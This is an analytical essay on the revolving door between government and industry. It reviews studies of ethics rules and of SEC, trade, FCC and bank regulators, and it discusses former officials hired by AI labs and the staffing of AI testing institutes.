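A similar rule for congressional staff provides a second test. Under the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, former staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary could not lobby their old employers in Congress for a year. Wirsching studied records of all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that, after the rule was introduced, staff moved disproportionately into jobs that paid less than the threshold.

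Congressional staff who stayed below the threshold for the ban on contacting old employers were more likely to become lobbyists than similar staff who didn't, and they brought in considerably more revenue early in their lobbying careers. These differences are close to a direct measure of the value of access, because both groups could use what they had learned in Congress but only one could contact old employers. However, the best-connected staff had the most to lose from the ban, which gave them the strongest reason to stay below the threshold. Some of the extra revenue of those below it may therefore have come from being better connected in the first place.

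Employers seem to have responded too. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a study by Cain and Drutman, who found that fewer of the staff covered by the 2007 rule became lobbyists, while demand rose for staff it didn't cover. A lobbying firm that wanted only expertise would have had little reason to switch, since the senior staff it covered knew as much as before and could still give private advice.

Evidence from the states is more mixed. Strickland found that longer cooling-off periods for state legislators didn't significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists. Law and Long found that ethics rules for state utility regulators temporarily lowered electricity prices for industrial customers but didn't change prices for homes or shops. Regulators under these rules served shorter terms and had trouble finding private jobs. That could mean employers had mainly wanted their contacts, or that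 less able people became regulators once the rules were in place.

Tenekedjieva found that state insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had been more lenient in office. On its own, this is evidence about favours. To learn about the value of contact, researchers could compare commissioners in a state that introduced a contact ban with those in similar states without one, and check whether insurers hired fewer of the commissioners subject to the ban or paid them less.

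### Comparing a contact ban with an employment ban

In principle, the difference between what the two kinds of ban cost an official reveals how much of a hire's value isn't access:

cost of an employment ban − cost of a contact ban = K + R

Pay during the ban can't be used to measure the value of contact, because under an employment ban it is always zero. Researchers would have to measure what officials give up to avoid each rule, as Kalmenovitz and colleagues did. Suppose, for illustration, that officials would give up $4,000 a year to avoid a contact ban and similar officials would give up $20,000 a year to avoid an employment ban. If both groups are equally likely to leave, contact accounts for a fifth of the $20,000. The rest is for knowledge, unless some of it is a reward for favours.

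US law has a few rules that are stricter than Section 207(c):

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they may not do | What an employer can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207(c) | Senior officials, for one year | Contact their old agency for someone else | All private advice, and contacts elsewhere |
| Section 1045 of the 2018 defence act | Generals, admirals and equivalent civilians, for one or two years | Lobby about defence matters, or help prepare others to do so | Technical and management knowledge |
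| Employment ban for senior bank examiners | Examiners with lasting responsibility for a bank, for one year | Take any pay from that bank | Nothing at that bank, but everything at other banks |

The Pentagon's rule covers behind-the-scenes help with lobbying as well as direct contact. A former general can help a company design a drone, but can't draft the talking points for its meeting with the Pentagon. Comparing this rule with an ordinary contact ban could therefore show how much employers value advice on whom to call and what to say, which AI labs probably want.

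The examiners' rule is the closest thing to a true employment ban, but it applies to one bank at a time. An examiner who has spent years at one large bank may join its rival the next day, where most of their knowledge of banking regulation is just as useful. What examiners would give up to avoid the ban therefore reflects only the part of their knowledge that is worth more to that bank than to any other, such as familiarity with its particular weaknesses.

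This ban doesn't depend on salary, so researchers couldn't look for bunching in pay, but they could look at assignments. The ban applies only to people who were a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year in government, so examiners who hope to work for a bank they oversee have a reason to switch to examining a different one well before they leave. If many switched and then joined their old bank, that would be a sign of how much they valued the job.

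CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) recommends varying post-employment rules by the agency a person leaves and the job they take. That variation would give researchers more to compare, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, because generals, bank examiners and SEC lawyers offer employers different things, and differences in what they give up would partly reflect their job markets. A cleaner test would need one agency to move from a contact ban to an employment ban, much as the SEC moved from no contact ban to a one-year ban in 2014.

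## What is known about officials who have joined AI labs

No agency that deals with AI labs has changed its rules in a way that would let researchers test whether the labs hire officials for their connections or their expertise. The evidence on the labs is mostly lists of hires and news reports about individuals.

The longest list, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), contained 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to work in the AI industry when the group published it on 3 August 2026. The group's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), published nine days later, gives a total of over 100. OpenAI had 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine, and Palantir, which sells software to the military, three. More than half worked elsewhere, because the group also counts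 chip makers, consultancies, industry associations and venture capital firms, so probably nearer 40 than 100 went to a frontier lab.

The list can't show that AI companies hire unusually many officials, because the group searched for former officials at AI companies and has no comparable count for banks, hospitals or universities. The list covers only one party because the group wants to keep people with industry ties out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, so 100 people would be about 2.5% of one full set of appointees. The group also acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay, so some people on the list may have moved because they lost their government jobs.

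Counts of former Trump officials are smaller and less systematic. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese article about the labs' competition for connections in Washington, reported in October that Anthropic had appointed at least two that year and OpenAI at least three. The text came from the newswire Cailian Press, which quoted an American researcher but credited no earlier report. The article names the two at Anthropic, Chris Liddell and Sihao Huang, but only one at OpenAI, Thomas Lind. Dean Ball is almost certainly another. OpenAI hired one more, former Army secretary Dan Driscoll, in November, according to Carter's *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit* (2026).

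Nearly all of Biden's appointees lost their jobs at once in January 2025, while most of Trump's are still in theirs, so these figures don't mean that labs prefer Democrats.

### The jobs that former officials took

The table sorts nine of the best-documented recruits by the kind of work they do.

| Kind of work | Recruit | Earlier public post | Role at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI |
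| Strategy | Sihao Huang | Leader of the AI team at the White House science office | Head of frontier compute strategy, Anthropic |
| Government relations | Mariano-Florentino Cuellar | California Supreme Court justice | Chief global affairs officer, Anthropic |
| National security | Katrina Mulligan | Senior Pentagon official for special operations | Head of national security partnerships, OpenAI |
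| National security | Thomas Lind | AI policy lead for the National Cyber Director | Cybersecurity and strategic risk, OpenAI |
| Corporate security | Aristedes Mahairas | FBI | Global head of corporate security, OpenAI |
| Board | Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff | Director, Anthropic |
| Board | Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at CAISI | Director, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation |
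| Outside advice | Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Adviser, Anthropic |

Expertise is the natural explanation for the security hires. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mahairas spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that include monitoring its own staff, and it warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities. A former agent with friends at the FBI may hear about threats sooner, but protecting a lab from spies doesn't require influence over policy.

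None of the nine is mainly a lobbyist, although Cuellar manages Anthropic's relations with the US government. When OpenAI added in-house lobbyists in spring 2026, it recruited from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms $1.54 million in the first half of 2026. The Revolving Door Project notes that one of them, Ballard Partners, has links to Trump, so Anthropic may be getting its Republican contacts through outside firms instead of hiring people who have them.

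OpenAI has looked for both contacts and knowledge for at least one job. It advertised for a *US Executive Branch Lead, Global Affairs* to "build and maintain strong relationships" with decision-makers in the White House and federal agencies, track federal policy and help write position papers. The advertisement is better evidence than a press release, because a company has to tell applicants what the work involves.

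Former government testers would be the most worrying recruits, and two leading figures from CAISI have gone to labs. According to The Daily Beast, Anthropic recruited Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council. Christiano, who designed CAISI's tests of frontier models, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he still advises a Commerce Department office and will recuse himself from government work on OpenAI, including evaluations of its models. OpenAI's foundation therefore gains an expert whom the government can no longer use to test OpenAI's models. Junior evaluators rarely make the news when they change jobs, so nobody outside the labs knows how many have joined them.

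### Timing and party

Labs that want access are likely to hire people soon after they leave office and to prefer those whose friends are still in power. Party is likely to matter much less to labs that want knowledge. Labs that are repaying favours are likely to hire officials whose decisions helped them.

The access explanation does not fit the Biden officials well. Their party was out of power when they joined the labs, and most of their political colleagues had also left government. They may still know career staff, and the Revolving Door Project believes that labs are preparing for the next Democratic president. But a lab that hired them in 2025 would have to pay them for up to four years before their political contacts became useful.

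Former officials can be a liability to the labs that hire them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote a post criticising Anthropic for employing Biden's AI staff. It got nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

In 2026 the labs turned to hiring people who had worked for Trump. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told a source cited by Eastmoney that labs know the administration can hurt them in many ways, including through procurement and export controls. She thinks they learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. This supports the explanation that labs hire officials for access, but labs that only wanted up-to-date knowledge of AI policy would also have hired Trump's officials as they became available.

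Two officials moved quickly. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Lind planned to leave government, and OpenAI confirmed around the start of October that it had hired him. Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after leaving the Pentagon. Section 207(c) should stop him from lobbying his old department until about September 2027, so OpenAI can't directly use his best contacts for most of his first year. A company that wanted only those contacts might have waited, unless it feared a rival would hire him first.

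Liddell's move is harder to explain by timing, because he left the White House at the end of Trump's first term in January 2021, five years before Anthropic appointed him. Emery and Faccio found no increase in government contracts after firms hired people who had been out of government for a long time. But Trump's return to office may have made Liddell's old contacts useful again. He had also been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026), so he would have been a plausible director even without government experience.

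Cuellar is not aligned with the party in power. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that Anthropic gave him the job while it was fighting the Trump administration over the Pentagon's blacklist and export controls. A Democratic governor had put Cuellar on California's highest court, and he had since led the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He was a strange choice if Anthropic mainly wanted connections in the White House.

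The same is true of Sunak, whose Conservative Party lost power in Britain in 2024, and of George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor. When Osborne joined OpenAI, Peers asked in *OpenAI Lands Its British Politician* why American technology firms find former British ministers so appealing. One possible answer is that a former prime minister or chancellor can get a meeting in almost any capital. That access doesn't depend on former colleagues, so a ban on contacting an old department would barely affect it.

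### Looking for favours

None of these cases contains good evidence that a job was a reward. While Kelly was director, the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024, so there was no obvious favour to her future employer. Any favour would more likely have been in how the institute's staff tested the models or reported the results, which outsiders can't see.

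Ball was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). Parts of the plan may have pleased OpenAI, but a friendlier national policy would also benefit its rivals, so a single company has little reason to reward its author with a job. Ball also spent time at a think tank before joining OpenAI, which makes a direct exchange less likely, though a company could delay the reward.

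The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser to Biden, brought in staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. Some critics consider this a conflict of interest. The ties came before the government jobs, so any conflict would come from loyalty or shared beliefs rather than the promise of a later reward.

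Personal ties in AI also tend to predate government careers. Christiano lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI, according to Financial News. He also belonged to a body that oversees Anthropic until he joined the government in 2024. A researcher who counted only friendships made in government would miss these connections.

### What the companies and their critics say

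The companies attribute their hires almost entirely to knowledge and judgement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, cited Liddell's experience in technology and governance. Jason Kwon said OpenAI would benefit from having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking", according to Axios. OpenAI said Driscoll's newly created role would focus on how AI can improve national security.

The Revolving Door Project sees the hiring of former officials as a way for AI labs to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Yet it describes OpenAI's Biden recruits as bringing "a fountain of knowledge", and some of its examples involve expertise. Two of the people it cites, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip factories. OpenAI needs enormous numbers of chips, so it could use what they know about expanding the supply even if they never called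 a former colleague. The group and the companies seem to disagree less about what these people know than about whether it is good for the public that OpenAI has that knowledge.

More case studies wouldn't settle the matter, because a senior official's career usually fits all three explanations. Case studies also leave out the candidates the labs turned down. Hiring Lind would be evidence that OpenAI valued access if it had turned down people who knew more about cybersecurity but had no friends in the White House, and evidence that it valued knowledge if he was the best expert it considered.

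### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would start with every official who worked on AI, including those who never joined a lab. It would need complete career histories, because some officials work elsewhere before joining a lab. Ann O'Leary, who had worked in government, advised OpenAI as a lawyer before becoming its head of global policy, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*. As her client, OpenAI had already seen the quality of her work, which a list of former officials would not show.

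They would then record what each lab wanted from each government office and whether it succeeded. With one observation for every lab, office and quarter, the model would be:

Y(l,o,t) = k·Hired + a·(Hired × Free) + r·Before + lab–office effect + office–quarter effect + lab–quarter effect + error

Y is 1 if office o makes a decision in quarter t that lab l wanted, such as signing a contract or granting an export licence, and 0 otherwise. Hired is 1 once the lab employs someone from that office. Free is 1 when Section 207(c) allows that person to contact the office, because the ban either never applied or has ended. Before is 1 during the person's last year in government.

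The coefficient k measures how much a recruit helps while the ban keeps them from contacting their old office, mostly through knowledge but also through any contacts elsewhere. The coefficient a measures the extra benefit once contact is legal. A positive r would mean the lab was already doing better before the official left, which would be a warning sign of favours. It could also mean that labs recruit from offices where their business is growing, as Emery and Faccio suspected government contractors do. To tell favours from this kind of recruitment, researchers could compare decisions the official made personally with those made by colleagues in the same office.

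The fixed effects serve the same purpose as in Emery and Faccio's model. The lab–quarter effect is especially important because labs have increased their lobbying while hiring officials. Anthropic, for example, spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

One difficulty is that recruits may simply become more useful after a year in the job. Officials whom the ban never covered can show how large that effect is. Suppose that labs with covered recruits get the decision they want 30% of the time during the ban and 45% afterwards, while labs with uncovered recruits go from 35% to 40% over the same period. The estimated value of contact is then

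a = (45 − 30) − (40 − 35) = 10 percentage points

Contact logs would show whether the recruits were behind this increase. If decisions improved after the ban but the recruit never contacted the old office, access would be an unlikely reason. Ordinary lobbying disclosures name the agencies a company lobbied but not the individual officials, so researchers would need calendars and meeting records. They could request many of these under freedom of information law, which doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. Records can also miss informal arrangements. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials at CAISI have been reporting informally to a White House office. A recruit with friends in that office might influence testing without appearing in CAISI's records.

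### Whether there are enough hires

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average success rate and d is the size of the effect. With a success rate of 40% and an effect of 10 points, n is 16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01, so the study would need about 380 recruits whom the ban covered and 380 whom it didn't. This assumes that lasting differences between recruits, which the comparison over time removes, account for about half of the variation in results.

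OpenAI and Anthropic have about 40 known recruits from the Biden and Trump administrations combined. If the ban covered half of them, the study could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 44 points. With 100 people from the wider industry, the effect would still need to be at least about 28 points. Following each person over many quarters and offices would help only a little, because those observations aren't independent. At the rate of hiring since January 2025, the two labs would take more than thirty years to hire enough people.

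The available recruits are also unsuitable for the study in one respect. For Biden officials who stayed until the end, the one-year ban expired in January 2026, when the other party controlled the White House, so the study would measure how much it helps to be allowed to contact an administration that may not want to hear from them. Estimating r would be harder still, because few recruits had made repeated decisions about individual labs. Among the people named here, Kelly and Christiano are the clearest candidates.

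Outside lobbyists are a more promising group to study. They received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. At the average of $63,200 per lobbying report in Bertrand and colleagues' older data, that would be about 2,000 reports a year. Researchers could use these reports to repeat the test of what happens to a lobbyist's revenue when a former boss leaves office. The results would show what AI companies pay for connections when they hire a lobbying firm, but not why they hire former officials themselves.

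To learn about staff, researchers could adapt the survey experiment by Miller and colleagues. If 60 people who hire for AI companies each made ten choices between two invented candidates, they would assess 1,200 candidates, half of them with useful contacts. By the same rule of thumb, 400 candidates in each half would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points. The study would need somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar, and 600 in each half allows for that. The main obstacle would be persuading the labs to let their recruiters take part.

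## How regulators recruited from industry treat their old employers

Hiring from the industry it oversees could make a regulator better or worse at its job. A former auditor knows where companies tend to hide bad numbers and may find problems that a lifelong official would miss, but may also go easy on old colleagues. Because one person can do both, researchers have to compare how recruits treat the firms they are tied to with how they treat other firms.

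Regulators recruited from industry may be lenient because they sincerely share the industry's views, even if they feel no loyalty to their old employers and don't hope to return. Scholars call this cultural capture. AI has too few cases to study, but accounting, trade, broadcasting, banking and defence have longer records.

### Accountants who review their old firm's clients

The most detailed evidence comes from the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance. Its staff read companies' financial statements and write to the companies about anything that looks wrong. Many of them used to work for one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit most public companies. As a result, they often review accounts that their old firm approved.

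Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, used freedom of information requests to trace the careers of more than 250 of these accountants, and studied over 19,000 reviews. They counted an examiner as connected if the examiner's old firm had audited the company under review. To find out which examiners missed errors, they looked at accounts that the company later had to correct.

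Teams with a connected examiner were about 30% less likely to catch the error. In the McCombs School of Business' later summary of the research, *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, teams without a connected examiner caught 32% of errors and teams with one caught 16 to 19%, depending on team size, which makes connected teams 40 to 50% less likely to catch an error. The 30% figure may come from an earlier draft or adjust for differences between the companies. The true detection rates are probably lower for both groups, since the sample leaves out errors that nobody ever found.

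Connected examiners were less likely to ask about the part of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. When they did ask, the company was less likely to correct it. Connected examiners also made fewer comments on accounting and pushed back less when companies replied.

The comparison is useful because it roughly holds expertise constant. About 76% of the reviewers had a Big Four background, so many of the reviews without a connected examiner must have involved people from a rival firm. A former Deloitte accountant knows as much about accounting when reviewing a KPMG client as when reviewing a Deloitte one. Familiarity with Deloitte's audit methods should, if anything, make its clients easier to review, but connected examiners did worse.

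The SEC seems to be aware of the problem. In their first year, examiners had only a 3% chance of reviewing a company that their old firm had audited. By the second year the chance was 25%, about what random assignment would produce if four firms audited every company in equal shares. But the bias was strongest during an examiner's first three to five years and then began to taper off, so the SEC's precaution ends too early. The bias was also weaker among examiners who had worked elsewhere for longer between the accounting firm and the SEC.

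Toynbee suspects that examiners don't know they are biased. The bias appears even when they have no financial interest in the company and no continuing relationship with it or its auditor, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, written by one of the researchers. The article attributes the fading of the bias to a change in professional identity as recruits absorb the norms of their new workplace.

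### Companies that lobby less once a former employee is inside

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) develops American trade policy, including tariffs. Much of this work is very specific. For example, a company that makes electrical connectors wants officials to know which product codes it would like kept off a tariff list, and an official who used to work there may already know.

Lee and You, in *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking*, studied whether companies lobby less when they have a former employee at USTR. They identified 195 officials with earlier ties to 167 firms between 1997 and 2017, mostly as employees but sometimes as outside lobbyists. One of the officials was Timothy Stratford, who was General Motors' general counsel in China before taking charge of USTR's China policy in 2005. The researchers compared each firm with itself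 in other years:

lobbying = firm effect + year effect + β × (number of connected officials in the previous year) + error

One more connected official was associated with a fall of about 39% in a firm's annual lobbying spending (β = −0.50, with spending in logarithms). The standard error of 0.21 means the fall could plausibly be anything from 8% to 60%. Firms also became 5 percentage points less likely to sit on a USTR advisory committee; the average likelihood was 33%.

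Firms did not cut back when USTR employed someone who would join them only later, so the change seems to come from past ties rather than the prospect of hiring the official.

Lee and You's explanation is that the official already understands the firm's business, so the firm has less to explain. They warn that a company can lobby less while having more influence. But they did not measure whether USTR's decisions favoured these firms, and a former employee could even make things harder for a company. In a mathematical model by Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, recruits from interest groups make the government better at developing policy, which strengthens its bargaining position.

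Lee and You also tried to rule out that firms had replaced formal lobbying with informal contact with a friend. They reasoned that if knowledge mattered, the effect should be larger for officials with law degrees and for those in technical offices. The results barely support this. Lobbying spending fell by about 42% when the official had a law degree and 39% when they didn't. It fell by about 39% when the official worked on industries, regions or legal issues, and by 52% when they worked in public relations or congressional affairs, where informal contact is easier.

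Rank made a clearer difference. Spending fell by about 59% when the official had joined USTR on an above-average salary, and by a statistically insignificant 25% otherwise. But a senior official is better placed to help an old employer whether through knowledge, loyalty or personal contact, so this difference doesn't show which of them is responsible.

Another possible explanation is that a company whose trade specialist has just left for the government lobbies less because it has nobody to do the work. The effect was strongest in the official's first year at USTR and then faded, as expected if the company was hiring a replacement. But a vacancy can't explain the result for officials who had left the firm years earlier.

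Egerod and McCrain found that lobbying firms earned more after one of their lobbyists joined the government, which seems to suggest the opposite. But a lobbying firm can sell its new connection to clients, while a manufacturer saves money by using the connection for its own business.

### Votes at the communications regulator

The oldest dispute about recruits from industry concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Lee and You report that Gormley (1979) found that commissioners who had worked in a regulated industry were likely to vote in its favour. According to Emery and Faccio, Cohen (1986) extended the analysis to how commissioners left the agency, and found that an industry background was unimportant in explaining their votes.

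Cohen's approach has an advantage over looking only at commissioners' backgrounds. Someone who came from broadcasting may also plan to go back to it, so favoring the industry could reflect ambition rather than loyalty. But only a few commissioners serve at any one time, so one or two unusual people could change either result.

Even if Cohen was right, the FCC could still have been too close to the industry. In *A Modest Proposal To Reform the Federal Communications Commission*, Geller (1974) argued that the FCC's root problem was "overidentification" with the powerful companies it regulated. A commissioner who has never worked in broadcasting can come to see things as broadcasters do after years of meetings with them. If all the commissioners come to share that view, comparing their votes by background will show no difference. Cohen's finding is therefore evidence against loyalty to a former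 industry, but not against cultural capture.

Geller wanted to give commissioners 15-year terms and bar them from reappointment. This would make them more independent of politicians and companies, but would also give them longer to absorb the industry's outlook.

Cox and Thomas (2019) argue in *Revolving Elites* that the neglected risk at the SEC is cultural capture, in which senior staff recruited from outside bring the industry's outlook with them. A division head decides what counts as a serious problem, and junior staff who have never worked in the industry follow that lead. A study that compared only junior staff would miss this influence.

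In real cases, a shared outlook is hard to distinguish from self-interest. Thomas White pushed to privatise the utilities on army bases, first as an executive at the energy company Enron and then as Secretary of the Army. He may well have believed in privatisation, but *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) reports that he also failed to sell his financial interests in Enron on time.

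### What investors expect when an insider joins the government

Luechinger and Moser used share prices to estimate what companies gain from such appointments. They traced 383 people nominated by presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama for Pentagon jobs that need Senate approval. In 85 cases, they could link news of a government appointment to a listed company where the nominee was, or had been within the previous two years, an employee, executive, director or adviser.

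They measured the abnormal return, which is the part of a share-price movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises by 0.5%, the share should rise by 0.6%. If it actually rises by 1.42%, the abnormal return is 0.82%.

The average gain on the day of the announcement was 0.82%, or $82 million for a company worth $10 billion. The gain was 1.20% when the news was more of a surprise, and it was also larger for top Pentagon posts. It was slightly smaller after the researchers allowed for movements in the company's whole industry.

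Shares also rose, by 0.93%, in 19 cases where the nominee had already left the company, which suggests that investors weren't just glad to see the executive go. When a nominee withdrew or died, the company's shares fell by 0.52%, although this rests on 13 cases and could be due to chance. In the published version, Luechinger and Moser (2014) found no effect on close competitors, but found that political connections increased the amount the government bought from a firm.

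Part of the gain is already in the price if people expect an appointment. Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door and the US Cabinet*, dealt with this by using betting odds on who would join the first Trump cabinet and the Biden cabinet. The basic correction is

full value = rise in share price ÷ rise in the probability of appointment

Koch and colleagues found that shares rose strongly for nominees' companies and fell modestly for those of the runners-up. If, for example, a nomination raises someone's chance of being appointed from 60% to 100% and their company's shares rise by 0.8%, the appointment is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2% of the company's value.

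Not every powerful insider has had this effect. Luechinger and Moser cite work by Fisman and colleagues that found no significant reaction to news about Vice President Dick Cheney among companies connected to him.

Luechinger and Moser find it hard to explain the share-price gains except by conflicts of interest. One alternative is that an appointee knows an old employer's product is good and corrects officials who had undervalued it. Kwak (2012) accepts that industry experts may bring the government valuable skills, but uses the share-price results to argue that "it's not just the public good that benefits".

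### Former bankers who supervise banks

European banking offers a better test of whether investors expect skill or favouritism, because researchers could compare former bankers in general with people who had worked for a particular bank. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2026) uses the CVs of 185 people who sat on the boards of 13 national supervisors between 2002 and 2019. Nearly 40% had worked in finance, and about a quarter had been managers there.

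On average, bank shares did not react when someone with a finance background joined the supervisor's board. The exception was 19 appointments of people who had once worked for a bank in the sample. Their old banks' shares rose by 0.85% over two days, but the gain disappeared by the end of the week. Competing banks' shares fell around the same time.

The fall among competitors suggests that investors expected favouritism, since a skilled supervisor who made the whole banking system safer should benefit rivals too. The appointee might also understand the old bank's risks especially well, but it isn't obvious why shareholders would welcome that. Colonnello and colleagues prefer the favouritism explanation, though they say their method can't fully separate it from competence.

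Investors may have been wrong. Colonnello and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of former financiers on a supervisor's board and how much capital banks held or how fast they grew. These estimates are imprecise, and they cover all the sampled banks in a country, so they could miss lenient treatment of one bank.

The findings have also weakened over time. Colonnello and colleagues' 2023 draft reported that appointments of former bankers in general raised share prices. According to Charles-Cadogan's summary, the earlier research also linked former financiers on supervisory boards to lower capital and faster growth, which would suggest lenient supervision. Of these findings, the 2026 revision keeps only a weak link between former finance managers and lower capital.

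The gains at the Pentagon lasted longer and were still visible four weeks later. This may be because Pentagon officials choose suppliers, which can be worth a great deal to the company chosen, whereas a single member of a bank supervisor's board has to persuade the other members.

### Loyalty, outlook, ambition or skill

The possible mechanisms make different predictions about who benefits and when.

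| Mechanism | Who should benefit | How it should change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The old employer | Fades as old ties weaken |
| Shared outlook | Any firm that does things in a way the recruit thinks normal | Fades only if the recruit's new colleagues think differently |
| Hope of returning | The old employer and other likely employers | Grows as the recruit prepares to leave |
| Expertise | The public | Fades as industry practice changes |

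Kubic and colleagues' SEC study comes closest to separating these explanations. A lack of expertise can't easily explain why examiners missed errors at their old firm's clients, since similar accountants caught more errors elsewhere. Hope of returning to the firm doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the bias was strongest soon after examiners arrived at the SEC. However, the bias may have faded because examiners who planned to return left within a few years, while those who stayed never wanted to go back.

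Colonnello and colleagues' career data also suggest that few recruits return to their old employer. Of 41 supervisors with a finance background who had left office, 23 took private jobs in finance, but only one went back to the same bank. Supervisors who hoped to return to finance in general would have a reason to go easy on every bank. Bank shares should then have risen when any former financier joined a supervisory agency's board, but they didn't.

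According to the McCombs School of Business, The New York Times reported in 2021 that former Big Four tax lawyers at the US Treasury had drafted rules that helped their old clients, then returned to their old firms with promotions and raises.

The SEC study can't separate loyalty from a shared outlook. An examiner who trained at Deloitte may fail to question a method because they learned it there, not because they feel loyal to the firm. Companies that change auditors could provide a test. If a company has moved from Deloitte to KPMG, an examiner who came from Deloitte has little reason to protect it, but its accounts may still follow methods that Deloitte approved. If the examiner kept missing errors in those accounts after the change, the cause would probably be a shared outlook, but if they started catching them, loyalty would be the more likely explanation for the earlier misses.

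### When expertise outweighs bias

Time since the old job seems to matter most. SEC examiners became less biased after three to five years, or if they had worked elsewhere in between. Colonnello and colleagues found that bank shares rose more when the new supervisor had worked in finance within the previous five years. Share-price reactions were less favourable where the law restricted moves from industry into public office, which suggests investors expected such rules to reduce favouritism.

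It also matters which cases the recruit handles. Suppose a recruit catches 32% of errors at most companies but only 17.5%, the middle of the SEC range, at companies tied to the old employer. If c is the share of cases with such a tie, the recruit's overall rate is

32(1 − c) + 17.5c = 32 − 14.5c

These estimates are rough because the SEC figures describe teams, not individuals. If 25% of cases had a tie, as in the SEC's second-year figure, the recruit would catch about 28% of errors. At the first-year figure of 3%, the recruit would catch almost 32%. For comparison, assume an invented rate of 27% in all cases for an official with no industry background. The recruit would then be the better choice as long as fewer than about a third of cases had a tie. An agency that oversees thousands of companies can easily stay below that share, but CAISI and UK AISI would find it harder because they test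 models from only a few labs.

Senior recruits are the hardest to keep away from their old employers. The SEC can give an examiner a different file, but a navy secretary can't easily avoid one of the country's main shipbuilders. Donald Winter came to that job from Northrop Grumman and received a waiver to take part in decisions about the company. William Lynn, an executive at the defence contractor Raytheon, became deputy defence secretary in 2009 after President Obama tightened the rules on recusal, and received a waiver from those rules the same day.

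## Whether AI oversight staffed by former lab employees can be credible

AI testing bodies face the same conflict of interest as the navy secretary, because the few companies whose models they test also trained many of the people best able to test them. A government could avoid this conflict by never hiring from a lab, but its evaluators might then not know what to look for.

### Who does the testing

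The documented cases mostly involve senior staff. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining in 2024. Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, also came from DeepMind. Together with Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, they have had a large say in what the institute tests and how. Before working at CAISI, Paul Christiano ran the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people intend.

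Collin Burns was the only CAISI director who came from an AI lab. Elizabeth Kelly had been an economic adviser in the Biden White House, Chris Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, and Arvind Raman, the acting head, was an engineering dean.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has relied more on career officials. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, had already spent decades at the Commission. The office hired technical specialists on fixed-term contracts and asked outside experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting of its code of practice for developers.

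Testing bodies pay well for government jobs but much less than the labs. In 2025, UK AISI advertised research and engineering jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The standard US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year, including the supplement for expensive cities. Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs at salaries starting above $300,000, before any shares. Two years at the top of the federal scale would have cost such an engineer more than $200,000 in salary.

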